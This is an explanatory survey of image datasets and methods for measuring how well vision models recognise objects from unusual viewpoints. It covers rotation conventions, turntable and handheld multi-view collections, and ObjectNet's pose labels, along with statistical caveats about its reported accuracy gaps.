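# Datasets for Measuring How Well Vision Models Recognise Objects from Different Viewpoints

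## What viewpoint robustness means and how viewpoint is described

Viewpoint robustness is how reliably a computer vision model gives correct answers about an object when the camera angle changes. Researchers measure it with image datasets in which the angle varies in a known way. The models take an image and return a label such as "school bus" or, in newer systems, an answer in ordinary text. Most were trained on photographs people posted online, which tend to show objects from a few familiar angles.

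*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google, on computer-generated pictures of a school bus. The classifier recognised the front view with high confidence but misidentified the bus when it was flipped over or moved very close to the camera. It also failed on real photographs of objects in strange poses. The best of the 38 networks tested in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) mistook a tank at 90° for a shield. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024), networks given the choice between "stretcher" and "matchstick" for a picture of a tilted stretcher chose "matchstick", while most people answered correctly after seeing the picture for 40 milliseconds.

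### Coordinates for viewpoint and pose

*Viewpoint* is the position and direction of the camera relative to the object. *Pose* describes the same geometric relation as the position and orientation of the object relative to the camera. Six numbers specify a pose: three for position (left or right, up or down, and distance from the camera) and three for rotation. Position mostly determines where the object appears in the frame and how large it looks, while rotation determines which of its sides the camera can see.

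Rotation angles are measured from a *canonical pose*, an agreed reference orientation for a category, such as a car upright and facing forward. If the car is at the centre of a globe and the camera is on the surface pointing inward, *azimuth* is the camera's angle around the car, like longitude, and *elevation* is its angle above or below the car, like latitude. *In-plane rotation* is the turn of the image about the line of sight, as when a photographer tilts the phone sideways. Changing the azimuth or elevation (out-of-plane rotation) brings some surfaces into view and hides others, while in-plane rotation shows the same surfaces turned within the image.

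Some objects have no usable reference orientation. Ollikka and colleagues left out balls, which look the same from everywhere, and pens, which have no upright position. Similarly, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) excluded 27 of 100 candidate objects from the rotation test in *Rotated, but How Far?* because symmetry made their orientation ambiguous.

Software usually stores the three rotation numbers as a 3×3 matrix. Multiplying the matrix by the coordinates of a point on the object gives the point's new coordinates. Alcorn and colleagues build the matrix from three turns:

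R = R_yaw · R_pitch · R_roll

Yaw is a turn about the vertical axis, pitch a turn about the left–right axis, and roll a turn about the axis that runs from the camera into the scene. The product acts from right to left, so the object rolls first, then pitches, then yaws. The full pose consists of this rotation and three position coordinates.

Azimuth, elevation and in-plane rotation use the same three axes as roll, pitch and yaw, but in the opposite order, with the turn about the line of sight last. A "roll of 30°" in one dataset is therefore an in-plane rotation of 30° only if no pitch or yaw follows it, so anyone comparing angles across datasets has to check the conventions first.

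A single number for how far apart two orientations lie avoids part of this trouble. For two rotation matrices R₁ and R₂ it is

θ = arccos( (trace(R₁ᵀR₂) − 1) / 2 )

The trace is the sum of the matrix's three diagonal entries. The transpose R₁ᵀ undoes the first rotation, so R₁ᵀR₂ is the rotation from one orientation to the other. This product is a single rotation by some angle θ about some axis. If the axis is the unit vector (x, y, z) and c = cos θ, the diagonal entries are x²(1−c)+c, y²(1−c)+c and z²(1−c)+c. Because x²+y²+z² = 1, they add up to 1+2c, and solving for θ gives the formula.

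Take a chair in its canonical pose, for which R₁ is the identity matrix and drops out. For the second picture, pitch the chair by 90° and then yaw it by 90°:

```
                              |  0   1   0 |
R₂ = R_yaw(90°)·R_pitch(90°) = |  0   0  −1 |
                              | −1   0   0 |
```

The diagonal holds only zeros, so the trace is 0 and θ = arccos(−1/2) = 120°. Adding the two turns would have given 180°.

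If two pictures differ only in azimuth, the formula reduces to the shorter angle around the circle, θ = min(|a₁ − a₂|, 360° − |a₁ − a₂|). Wang and colleagues use this form for turntable photographs taken at 5° steps, where views at 350° and 20° are 30° apart. However, θ doesn't include the direction of the turn. A side view of a car and a view of its roof are both 90° from the front view but may differ considerably in difficulty, so a dataset should record all three rotation angles even if a study reports only θ.

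### Moving the camera and turning the object

A photographer can get a side view of a car by walking a quarter of the way round it, or by standing still while the car turns on a platform. The car's outline and its pose relative to the camera are the same in both cases, but much of the rest of the picture differs.

One difference between moving the camera and turning the object is the lighting. When a photographer walks around a car, the light falling on each patch of paint stays the same and only the reflections shift. When the car turns, its surfaces move into and out of the sunlight. *Dynamic Inverse Rendering for Enhanced Material-Lighting Decomposition* (2026) recovers an object's material from video of it turning in front of a fixed camera, because each point on the surface then appears under many lighting conditions.

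The background, by contrast, changes behind the car when the photographer walks and stays the same when the platform turns. Gravity also makes rolling the camera different from tipping the object over. Rolling the camera by 90° rotates the chair, floor and horizon together in the image, whereas laying the chair on its side rotates only the chair and leaves the horizon level.

Abbas and Deny rotated rendered objects in the image plane, once with the background left upright and once with the whole image rotated. The weaker networks did better with the upright background, while the best ones, including Noisy Student EfficientNet and SWAG, did better when the whole image was rotated. Abbas and Deny infer that upright scenery helps weak networks and that the mismatch between object and scene hurts strong ones. Consistent with this, the weaker networks lost accuracy when only the background was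 rotated, and only the strongest gained accuracy when the natural background was removed. Training on rotated images could explain the result for Noisy Student, but hardly for SWAG, whose training included no rotations.

*Toward Comprehensive 3D Grounding* (2026) describes OG-VLM, a more recent model that estimates the orientation of objects and also depends on upright images. Rotating the input image by 90° or 270° raised its error on the vertical axis to about 84°. Rotating it by 180°, which keeps vertical lines vertical, mainly worsened its estimate of which way objects faced.

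*PUG* (2023), a family of rendered datasets from Meta, reports separate scores for camera motion and object motion on 151 object categories. For yaw, each of the eleven models has two scores within two percentage points of each other. This is expected because the background is a plain salt flat, which changes little as the camera circles the object. For roll, every model does worse when the object turns than when the camera does. CLIP ViT-L/14, a model trained on pictures and their captions, scores 35.7% when the camera rolls and 26.4% when the object does. Part of that gap may be geometric, because the two rolls give the same outline only if the object's own roll axis points at the camera. The pitch scores can't be compared because the camera and the objects went through different sets of angles.

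A turntable collection mixes changes in viewpoint with changes in shading, while a collection of walk-around videos mixes them with changes in background, so the two measure different things even if both list the same azimuths. Psychologists met the same problem in experiments on people. Simons, Wang and Roddenberry questioned the assumption that rotating an object is equivalent to moving the observer in *Object recognition is mediated by extraretinal information*. People who walk round an object can also sense their own movement, but a model given a still image has no such information.

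### The ideal comparison

A *nuisance factor* is anything that changes the image without changing the correct label, such as viewpoint, background, size or lighting. Viewpoint robustness is how little a model's performance changes when only the viewpoint changes. It differs from accuracy, because a model that is wrong from every viewpoint also performs consistently.

A measurement that matches this definition changes only the viewpoint from which an object is seen. Ollikka and colleagues came close to this by rendering 3D models from 51 categories, upright and rotated, without any background, and asking for a choice between two names. They argue that because each comparison involves the same object, only rotation can explain a difference. Five vision networks averaged 99.6% on the upright pictures and 67.1% on the rotated ones, where guessing would give 50%. People with unlimited viewing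 time scored 98.0% on the upright pictures and 98.9% on the rotated ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that handles both images and text, scored 97.7% on the rotated pictures, so even in 2024 not every model had this weakness.

The way the pictures were selected may have enlarged the networks' drop, since 45 of the 96 rotated pictures were included because another network had failed on them. On the other 51, the five networks averaged 80.0%, which is still a clear loss. The experiment shows that rotation causes errors, but it does not measure the error rate over all possible poses.

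Even a renderer cannot change the viewpoint and hold everything else fixed. When the object and camera move relative to each other, a lamp can stay fixed relative to only one of them. A bus also covers less of the image from the front than from the side at the same distance. A careful study therefore states which of these effects it counts as part of viewpoint and which it holds constant.

Many unusual views are also *out-of-distribution* (OOD), meaning rare or absent in the model's training data. Alcorn and colleagues checked this for a sample of the poses that fooled Inception-v3. They searched the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the same category in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled web photographs, and found none that looked similar. The search could have missed a match because it relied on another network's internal features, which may themselves change with the angle.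 Outsiders cannot make even this check for a commercial model with undisclosed training data, so they can only judge whether a view is unusual for people or for some public collection.

### Why ordinary test sets fall short

ImageNet and similar collections cannot supply the ideal comparison, partly because photographers favour certain views. In *Learning about Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections*, Mezuman and Weiss took twelve categories for which psychologists had already established the *canonical view*, the one people like best. They downloaded 100 to 400 Google images for each category and sorted them by hand. In eleven categories, the most frequent view was the one people had rated highest, or its mirror image. For the horse, it was the second-highest-rated view. They usually found the same preferences in ImageNet, although the people who cleaned up that collection were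 not told to select particular views. The canonical view is different from the canonical pose, which is an object's reference orientation. People prefer to see a horse slightly off a pure side view, while in its reference orientation it might well face the camera.

A test set with this bias contains few difficult views, so failures on them have little effect on average accuracy. Consistent with this, *PUG* reports no statistically significant relation between accuracy on ImageNet and robustness on its rendered images, though eleven models is a small sample for such a test.

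The other obstacle is that each object usually appears in only one image. In ImageNet, a front view and a top view of a chair show two different chairs in two different rooms, so a model that fails on one of them may have failed because of the chair's design or the clutter around it rather than the viewpoint. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues add in *ObjectNet* that categories correlate with backgrounds, so a model can use the kitchen to recognise the kettle. The labels also mostly omit the viewing angle. *How useful is photo-realistic rendering for visual learning?* (2016) shows that two datasets of real images oversample certain views, and notes that people find it hard to label angles accurately.

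### Models and scores

*Top-1 accuracy* is the share of images for which the model's highest-scoring label is correct. *Top-5 accuracy* counts an image as correct if the right label is among the model's five highest-scoring labels.

Developers train a *foundation model* once on very broad data and then reuse it for many tasks; CLIP and DINOv3 are examples. A *vision-language model* takes images and text and either compares them, as CLIP does, or answers in text. LLaVA, an example from *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), joins CLIP's image encoder to a large language model.

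*Zero-shot classification* means labelling images with category names without training on examples from the dataset. CLIP does this by comparing an image with phrases such as "a photo of a chair" and taking the closest match.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier trained on a frozen model's internal features to find out what those features contain. The probe and the model's own answer can disagree. Wang and colleagues asked three vision-language models whether an object had turned by a small, medium or large angle. Probes on the models' last internal layer scored 17 to 19 points higher than the models' answers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

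### Four ways to obtain the images

Researchers can get pictures with known viewpoints in several ways. They can photograph one physical object from many angles, on a turntable or by walking round it. This keeps the object constant and the picture real, but a turntable rarely shows a car from below. They can ask many people to photograph their own belongings in assigned poses, as Barbu and colleagues did. This captures real homes and odd orientations, but nearly every picture shows a different object. They can also work out the pose in existing photographs, which are the most natural but reflect the photographers' habits.

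Rendering 3D models gives the most control, since a program sets each angle, lamp and background exactly. It also makes it easiest to search for views that a particular model gets wrong, which may take thousands of attempts. The drawback is the *reality gap*, the difference between a rendered image and a photograph of the same thing. *PUG* presents this trade-off between realism and control as inherent and uses Unreal Engine, software made for video games, to try to reduce it. According to its documentation, however, the quality of the 3D models behind its ImageNet-style pictures varies significantly.

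## Photographing the same object from many angles

Multi-view capture means photographing or filming one physical object from many viewpoints. Because every image shows the same object, differences between objects can't explain why a model recognises it in some images but not others.

Researchers photograph an object from many angles using either motorised equipment or a phone. With a turntable or camera rig, motors set the angle and the experimenter sets the lamps before each picture. With a phone, someone films the object while walking round it, and software later estimates the camera's positions. The rig collections below give exact angles for at most a thousand objects each, while the largest phone collections give approximate angles for hundreds of thousands.

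### Turntables and camera rigs

COIL-100, which Nene, Nayar and Murase documented in a 1996 Columbia University technical report, has the simplest setup. According to the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, each of 100 objects stood on a motorised turntable against a black background while a fixed colour camera took a picture every 5°. This produced 72 views per object and 7,200 pictures in all, under constant lighting.

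NORB added elevation and lighting. For this collection, LeCun, Huang and Bottou (2004), in *Learning Methods for Generic Object Recognition with Invariance to Pose and Lighting*, photographed 50 toys: ten each of four-legged animals, human figures, aeroplanes, trucks and cars. They painted every toy the same bright green and worked with greyscale pictures, so that only shape could give the category away. A computer then stepped through three settings:

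- The turntable went round in 36 steps of 10° (azimuth).
- An arm with two cameras, about as far apart as human eyes, stopped at 9 heights from 30° to 70° above the horizontal, 5° apart (elevation).
- Four studio lamps went on and off in 6 combinations.

The cameras recorded every combination of the three:

```
36 azimuths × 9 elevations × 6 lightings =  1,944 stereo pairs per toy
1,944 pairs × 50 toys                    = 97,200 stereo pairs
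```

NORB includes photographs of each toy at every combination of azimuth, elevation and lighting, which statisticians call a crossed design. Researchers can therefore compare two azimuths at the same elevation under the same lamps, or check whether a model fails on side views only in poor light. Because the toy turns under fixed lamps, changing the azimuth also changes the shading on it. Shading stays the same across elevations, since only the camera moves.

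For the downloadable version, Huang and LeCun (2004, *The NORB Dataset, V1.0*) kept 18 azimuths, 20° apart, from the original recordings. They also pasted the toys onto photographs of natural scenes, shifted and rescaled them slightly, and put a second toy near the edge of each picture as a distraction.

LeCun and colleagues trained classifiers on five toys per category and tested them on the other five. On plain backgrounds, a convolutional network got 6.6% of the test pictures wrong, while nearest-neighbour matching, which copies the label of the most similar training picture, got 18.4% wrong. The training and test pictures used the same azimuths, elevations and lamp settings, so these error rates measure recognition of new toys at familiar angles. To test unfamiliar angles, a researcher would have to divide the pictures differently, for example by training on elevations up to 50° and testing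 on the higher ones.

Adding background clutter and small shifts also raised the network's error to 16.7%, or 39.9% when it had the image from only one of the two cameras, even though the range of azimuths and elevations stayed the same. A NORB score therefore means little unless the reader knows which version of the dataset was used.

Geusebroek, Burghouts and Smeulders (2005) included more objects in *The Amsterdam Library of Object Images* (ALOI), 1,000 in all, but did not cross viewing angle with lighting. One camera, 30 cm above the table and 125 cm away (an elevation of roughly 14°), photographed each object at 72 turntable angles. In separate sessions, they varied the direction of the light in 24 ways and its colour in 12, without varying the view. ALOI has 110,250 images, including some stereo pairs, whereas crossing the 72 angles with the 24 light directions would have required 1,728,000.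 Researchers can therefore use ALOI to measure the separate effects of angle and lighting, but not how they combine.

Geusebroek and colleagues call ALOI's turntable views "in-plane" rotation, meaning the plane of the table, so the views differ in azimuth. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, list ALOI among the datasets with camera positions spread over a sphere, which is inconsistent with ALOI's single camera height.

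The largest of these rigs produced iLab-20M. *Improved Deep Learning of Object Category using Pose Information* (2016) describes 704 objects, mainly toy vehicles and model trains, photographed under a semicircular arch with 11 cameras. The rig used eight turntable positions, five lighting conditions and three focus settings, for a total of 11 × 8 × 5 × 3 = 1,320 images of each object on each background. The backgrounds were satellite photographs printed to the same scale as the toys. *CURE-OR* (2018) gives iLab-20M's size as 21,798,480 images, or about 23 backgrounds per object.

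The labels can be confusing here too, because the 2016 paper uses "azimuth" for the 11 cameras, while *What can we learn about CNNs from a large scale controlled object dataset?* (2015) uses it for the eight turns of the table.

### Recovering camera positions from a video

Turntables stayed popular because, as *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017) notes, they supply the pose annotation along with the picture. A phone video has no such record. *Structure from motion* (SfM) recovers it from the frames themselves, provided that the scene stays still while the camera moves. The usual program is COLMAP, which works roughly as follows:

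1. It finds small distinctive patches in each frame, such as the corner of a label or a knot in a floorboard, and describes each by a list of numbers that changes little when the angle changes slightly.
2. It matches patches between frames and discards the matches that don't fit a single movement of the camera.
3. It picks two frames with many good matches and computes how the camera turned and in which direction it moved between them. Each matched patch then gives two lines of sight, one from each camera position, and the patch lies where they nearly cross.
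4. It adds the other frames one by one. Patches with a known position in space fix the pose of the new camera, and the new camera helps to locate further patches.
5. It adjusts all cameras and points together so that the predicted positions of the patches in the images fall as close as possible to the observed ones.

The last step, *bundle adjustment*, minimises

```
Σ ‖ x_ij − π( K (R_i X_j + t_i) ) ‖²
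```

Here X_j is the position of point j in space, and x_ij is where it appears in frame i. The rotation R_i and the shift t_i describe the camera's pose, and the camera is at −R_iᵀt_i. K holds lens properties such as focal length, and π divides by depth to turn a point in space into a point in the picture.

This sum has the same value for infinitely many reconstructions. Rotating the whole scene by a matrix A, enlarging it by a factor s and shifting it by b turns each point X into sAX + b. If every camera changes to match, with R_i becoming R_iAᵀ and t_i becoming st_i − R_iAᵀb, then R_iX_j + t_i becomes s(R_iX_j + t_i), and dividing by depth removes the s. Every predicted picture is unchanged, so A, s and b can't be determined from the video. But the rotation from one frame to another is also unchanged, because (R₂Aᵀ)(R₁Aᵀ)ᵀ = R₂R₁ᵀ. SfM can therefore establish that two frames of a chair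 are 40° apart, but not that either of them shows the front.

Reizenstein, Shapovalov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Common Objects in 3D* that camera tracking usually relies on the background rather than the object. Tracking would fail on a mug turning in front of a motionless wall, because most patches would stay in place and the best solution would be a stationary camera. Tracking sometimes fails even on suitable videos, so Reizenstein and colleagues judged a sample of reconstructions by hand, trained a classifier on those judgements to assess the rest, and removed the 18% of videos with inaccurate tracking. Videos with shiny objects, bare rooms or shaky footage were probably removed more often, because they offer few patches to match.

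### Collections filmed by hand

Reizenstein and colleagues built the CO3D dataset from videos by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker chose an object from a given category, placed it on a solid surface and filmed it while walking a full circle round it. The dataset has nearly 19,000 videos in 50 categories, with 1.5 million frames in total. A second version, CO3Dv2, has about 40,000 objects, also in 50 categories.

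MVImgNet is much larger but covers less of each object. For *MVImgNet*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2023) had about 1,000 people film things from their daily lives, producing 219,188 videos in 238 categories. The instructions asked for videos of about ten seconds, with the object filling more than 15% of the picture and the camera moving in a half or full circle around it where possible. Yu and colleagues list the coverage as 180°. About 200 trained checkers reviewed the submissions. *DT-NVS* (2025), which trains an image generator on the dataset, reports that each object usually has around 30 images.

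Both collections have successors. *MVImgNet2.0* (2024) extends MVImgNet to about 520,000 objects in 515 categories, and most of its videos circle the object completely. *UnCommon Objects in 3D* (Liu, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) presents uCO3D, which has 170,000 objects in 1,070 categories. Workers filming for uCO3D moved the phone up and down in a wave as they circled the object, whereas those for CO3Dv2 kept to a plain circle. People checked each video individually, and VGGSfM, a newer program, replaced COLMAP.

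Amazon-Berkeley Objects (ABO) is a computer-generated equivalent of a turntable collection. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used its 3D models of 8,200 household items, each rendered at 72 azimuths with random elevations.

| Collection | Objects | Categories | Real or rendered | Elevation | Lighting control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COIL-100 | 100 | none | real | one camera height | fixed |
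| NORB | 50 toys | 5 | real, pasted onto backgrounds | 30° to 70° | 6 settings at every angle |
| ALOI | 1,000 | none | real | one height, about 14° | 24 directions, separate from the 72 views |
| iLab-20M | 704 toys | 15 | real, on printed backgrounds | set by 11 cameras on an arch | 5 settings at every angle |
| CO3D | 19,000 | 50 | real | chosen by the worker | none |
| MVImgNet | 220,000 | 238 | real | chosen by the worker | none |
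| MVImgNet2.0 | 520,000 | 515 | real | chosen by the worker | none |
| uCO3D | 170,000 | 1,070 | real | varies along a wave | none |
| ABO | 8,200 | 103 | rendered | random | varied |

Most of the large collections exist to help software reconstruct objects in 3D. The survey *Advances in 3D Generation* (2024) lists CO3D as a standard resource for that purpose, and Liu and colleagues evaluate uCO3D only by how well 3D models and image generators perform when trained on it. MVImgNet has broader aims, including image classification.

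Reizenstein and colleagues built their dataset for reconstruction, so they selected categories of stationary objects large enough to reconstruct. They drew their evaluation videos only from those that yielded a good cloud of surface points, about a quarter of all the videos filmed. That makes sense for comparing reconstruction methods, but it may leave out objects, such as glasses or wire baskets, that a recognition test ought to include.

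### What changes along with the angle

Neither procedure covers all the directions from which a camera could see an object. If those directions form a globe around the object, the share of the globe between elevations e₁ and e₂ is

(sin e₂ − sin e₁) / 2

NORB's cameras, at elevations from 30° to 70°, cover 22% of the sphere of possible viewpoints. They miss the level side view from which people usually see a car. A phone that moved between 10° and 30° while circling an object would cover 16%. The photographed collections contain almost no views from below because the objects stand on something, with a few exceptions such as the ceiling lamps in MVImgNet. "Full 360° coverage" in a dataset description therefore means only a full range of azimuths, or horizontal angles around the object.

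These collections also contain little in-plane rotation. The released NORB images are rotated by at most 5° either way, and people filming an object mostly hold the phone level.

In handheld videos, the background changes as the person walks, but so do the distance, the focus and whatever stands in front of the object. When Michalkiewicz and colleagues looked for CO3D frames at which models' internal features shifted abruptly, they found blurred and partly hidden objects as well as unusual views. If a model fails on the back of an armchair, the cause may be a table leg in the way rather than the viewpoint. Consecutive frames are also often nearly identical, so a hundred frames of one armchair are much weaker statistical evidence than single frames of a hundred armchairs.

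A rig keeps the distance constant and the backdrop known, and iLab-20M also treats focus as a setting. But NORB and iLab-20M use toys in place of real animals and vehicles, and a model that recognises a painted plastic truck under studio lamps may not recognise a real truck in the street.

### Lining up the objects

In NORB, the same azimuth label can refer to different views of different toys. LeCun and colleagues warn that they placed each toy on the turntable in a different starting position, so 0° may show one animal facing left and another facing 30° to the right. Accuracy averaged over all toys at azimuth 90° therefore mixes fronts, backs and sides. This is easy to fix by recording one correction angle for each of the 50 toys.

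The zero angle is just as arbitrary in a handheld collection, where 200,000 objects may need correcting. One way around this is to measure angles from a frame of the same video. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) tested how well models outline MVImgNet objects from new angles, taking each video's first frame as 0°. They had to drop laptops because no laptop video reached 90°. This method measures how far the camera has turned since the first frame, but doesn't distinguish a video that starts at the front of a sofa from one that starts behind it.

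Elevation is easier to compare than azimuth because it depends only on which way is up. Liu and colleagues aligned the objects in uCO3D automatically. They found the vertical by assuming that people hold their phones level, then centred and rescaled each object, turned it about the vertical until its longest horizontal direction lay along a fixed axis, and set the ground at height zero. A car's longest direction runs from bumper to bumper, but this doesn't show which end is the front, and a round table has no longest horizontal direction. Azimuths in uCO3D are therefore comparable for elongated objects, though they may be off by a half-turn, and much less comparable for compact ones.

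Liu and colleagues also built a 3D model of each object that can be rendered from any angle. To train an image generator, they rendered the objects from four standard viewpoints and discarded any object whose images CLIP rated as a poor match for its caption. Images filtered this way would make a biased recognition test, because the views on which CLIP does worst are the most likely to be missing.

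*The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations* (2018) describes a way to get aligned angles without a rig or reconstruction. Each of its 12 categories has a fixed starting view, with animals and vehicles upright and facing left. A person wearing a camera turned each object by hand at a steady speed, completing two full turns in 20 seconds. At 36° per second, a frame taken five seconds into the video shows the object after half a turn. The accuracy of the angles depends on how steadily the person turned the object, but within a category they are all measured from the same starting view.

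### Matching the collection to the question

COIL-100 and ALOI are suited to testing whether a system that has seen a particular object from some angles can recognise that same object from other angles. Neither has category labels, so they can't be used to test whether a model recognises a mug seen from above as a mug. The 5° steps between views let researchers measure how far a new view can be from the nearest known view before recognition fails.

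NORB, iLab-20M, CO3D and MVImgNet all have category labels, so a researcher can check whether a model names an object correctly in every view. But a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model has trouble with viewpoint, as an experiment by Yu and colleagues shows. They trained ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on ImageNet, and it scored 53.1% on MVImgNet. Adding five consecutive frames from each MVImgNet video to the training data raised the score to 77.3%.

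A single frame per video, together with digitally altered copies of it, brought the score to 71.5%, so the extra viewpoints explain at most part of the improvement. Five frames from more widely spaced angles gave 77.2%, no better than consecutive ones. The variance of the model's confidence, which Yu and colleagues use to measure consistency across views, fell from 0.207 with ImageNet alone to 0.105 with the altered copies and 0.102 with the consecutive frames. Most of the original weakness probably came from unfamiliarity with MVImgNet's style of picture and its 238 categories, only 65 of which also occur in ImageNet.

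Measuring accuracy at a specific viewing angle requires the most from a dataset. NORB supports this for elevation without changes, and for azimuth once the starting positions are corrected. Toybox supports it within each category. In uCO3D, elevation is only as accurate as the estimated vertical direction, and claims about front, side and back views require a person to check which view is which. Without further alignment, CO3D and MVImgNet support only claims about the angle between two views of the same object.

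## Having people photograph objects in assigned poses

Handheld collections contain few chairs lying on their sides and few teapots seen from below. To include such poses in ObjectNet, Barbu and colleagues paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to photograph household objects in randomly assigned orientations. The dataset has 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, and each photograph is labelled with the object's rotation, the camera angle and the room.

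### The procedure

Each photograph took a worker about a minute and a half, at roughly $10 an hour:

1. The worker picked an available object from a list of ten kinds, or asked for ten others. The software offered rare kinds more often to keep the categories similar in size.
2. The worker's phone described the object in one to four words. It showed no example picture, because that might have steered people towards objects that looked like the example.
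3. An animated box appeared with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair. It began in an ordinary position and turned to the assigned one. Another animation showed where to hold the camera.
4. The worker took the object to the assigned room and turned it to match the box, which the phone drew over the live camera picture.
5. The worker took the photograph and confirmed that it showed the right kind of object and wasn't too blurry.

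People photographed the objects in kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms, from the side, from the top or at 45°. Barbu and colleagues spread the 50 rotations evenly over a sphere, then moved any near the equator or a pole exactly onto it. The 50 rotations, 3 camera angles and 4 rooms give 600 combinations for each category, but a category has only about 160 photographs. Unlike NORB, ObjectNet therefore lacks at least 70% of the combinations in a typical category.

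The procedure also limits what the dataset can contain. Barbu and colleagues started from 420 household objects and dropped those that workers couldn't easily move, handle safely or agree on, along with 52 that were too rare. ObjectNet has no cars or animals, so it can't show whether a model recognises a car from above.

The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 photographs, and Barbu and colleagues rejected about 48% of them. Many workers who didn't have the object photographed a picture of it on a screen (23%). Another 20% came from centralised workplaces, where many workers would have used the same backgrounds. About 10% showed the wrong room, a face or private information, and some photographs had more than one of these problems. A stricter check would have removed objects that are hard for people to recognise, so the checkers rejected only photographs that clearly broke the rules, and some wrong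 labels got through.

### The drop from ImageNet

Barbu and colleagues tested six classifiers trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on the 113 categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Top-1 and top-5 accuracy were both 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on the same categories in ImageNet.

Viewpoint may account for only part of this drop. An ObjectNet chair may lie on its back in a bathroom with the camera overhead, so its rotation, background and camera angle all differ from those of a typical ImageNet chair. It is also a different chair in a different home, and a worker photographed it with a phone under indoor lighting. Any of these differences could lower accuracy, and comparing the two datasets can't separate their effects. Those effects are easier to separate with photographs that depart from the norm in a single factor, as in the later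 OOD-CV dataset, or with renderings that change one factor at a time.

Barbu and colleagues argued from a fine-tuning test that the difficulty lies in the controlled factors rather than in some superficial property of the photographs. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, on part of ObjectNet and tested it on the rest:

| Training photographs per category | Accuracy, 113 shared categories | Accuracy, all 313 categories |
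|---|---|---|
| none | 29% | not applicable |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

Eight images per category raised accuracy by 10 points on ObjectNet, compared with about 37 points on 11 other datasets. A model evidently can't adapt to ObjectNet just by learning its general style. But retraining the last layer leaves the network's internal features unchanged, so the test shows only that those features separate the categories poorly. Unusual rotations, clutter, small objects or wrong labels could each cause this.

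### Comparisons within ObjectNet

The labels allow a better test because the software assigned camera angles at random, so photographs taken from above and from the side should include a similar mix of homes, phones and objects. If a model does worse on one group, the camera angle is a plausible cause.

Barbu and colleagues broke down ResNet-152's accuracy in this way and reported gaps between the best and worst settings of about 20 points for rotation, 15 for camera angle and 15 for background. However, they ranked the settings separately within each object category before averaging across categories. This produces a gap even if the setting has no effect, because some setting will come out ahead by chance in each category.

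A rough calculation shows how large that gap could be. A shared category has about 164 photographs, or 55 per camera angle. If the model's true accuracy were 29% at every angle, each measured accuracy would have a standard error of

√(0.29 × 0.71 / 55) ≈ 0.06, or 6 points

The best and worst of three such measurements differ on average by 1.7 standard errors, or about 10 points. With four rooms and 41 photographs in each, the average difference would be 14 to 15 points. The real figures would be somewhat lower, because chance has less effect in categories that the model nearly always gets wrong, but chance could still account for most of the reported gaps for camera angle and background. Ranking rotations is even less reliable, because each rotation has only about three photographs per category.

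The same problem affects another of their findings, that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet levels if only the better-performing settings are kept. If they used the same photographs to choose those settings and to measure accuracy, luck would have raised the result. That would weaken the argument of a reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the machine-learning conference that published the work, who thought the finding ruled out other explanations such as lighting.

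A researcher can avoid this by choosing the groups in advance, for example by comparing all photographs taken from above with all those taken from the side. The shared categories have about 6,200 photographs per camera angle and 370 per rotation, enough to detect differences of several points.

Comparing how well models recognise objects from different sides requires both of ObjectNet's geometric labels, "rotation" and "viewpoint", because the viewpoint label gives only the camera angle in the room. For example, a photo taken from above a chair lying on its back shows the chair's front, as does a photo taken from in front of an upright chair.

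### How accurate the rotation labels are

Barbu and colleagues found that workers could match the assigned rotation to within about 20°, depending on the axis. This is coarse for a set of 50 rotations. If each rotation stands for a circular patch covering one fiftieth of the sphere, the patch's radius r satisfies

(1 − cos r) / 2 = 1/50, so r ≈ 16°

A 20° error can therefore leave an object closer to a neighbouring rotation than to the assigned one. The labels can support a comparison of upright and upside-down objects, but not of adjacent rotations.

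The files also record the rotation the software requested, not the one the worker achieved. Barbu and colleagues warn that the real rotations are less evenly spread than the labels suggest, because some objects are harder to turn than others. Pose therefore remains correlated with category. If workers tended to leave one kind of object upright when asked to turn it over, a model could score well on that object's "upside-down" photographs without being able to recognise it upside down. For clothes and other soft objects, workers lined up the front and top but could arrange the rest as they liked.

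Some rotations also change other things in the photo. Workers received no advice on keeping an object in position, so some propped it up and others held it. Another NeurIPS reviewer called these unnaturally placed or hand-held objects a new bias of the dataset. Assigning rotations at random doesn't remove this bias, because a hand is more likely to appear, and to hide part of the object, in rotations where the object can't stand by itself.

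Errors in the labels usually make the measured effect of rotation too small, because they put easy and difficult poses in the same group. The hands could make it too large. Measuring either effect would require annotating the actual pose in a sample of the photographs. A NeurIPS reviewer suggested that future collections use ARKit or ARCore, Apple's and Google's augmented-reality software, to record poses more accurately.

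### Cropping to the object

ObjectNet photographs often show several objects, while ImageNet photographs usually show a single one from close up. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, argued that this made Barbu and colleagues' test unfair to the classifiers, because a model that answers "table" for a photograph of a mug on a table has made a different kind of mistake from one that can't recognise the mug. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 photographs from the categories the two datasets share and ran six classifiers on the boxed regions.

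Cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points in Borji's own tests, and accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%. The improvement was only 10 to 15 points over Barbu and colleagues' published accuracies, because Borji's scores on whole photographs were lower than theirs. In the later version of the study, *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (2021), he suggests that they may have used data augmentation at test time, such as averaging over several altered copies of each image. He estimates that even if cropping added 30 points to their best results, accuracy would still be at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet.

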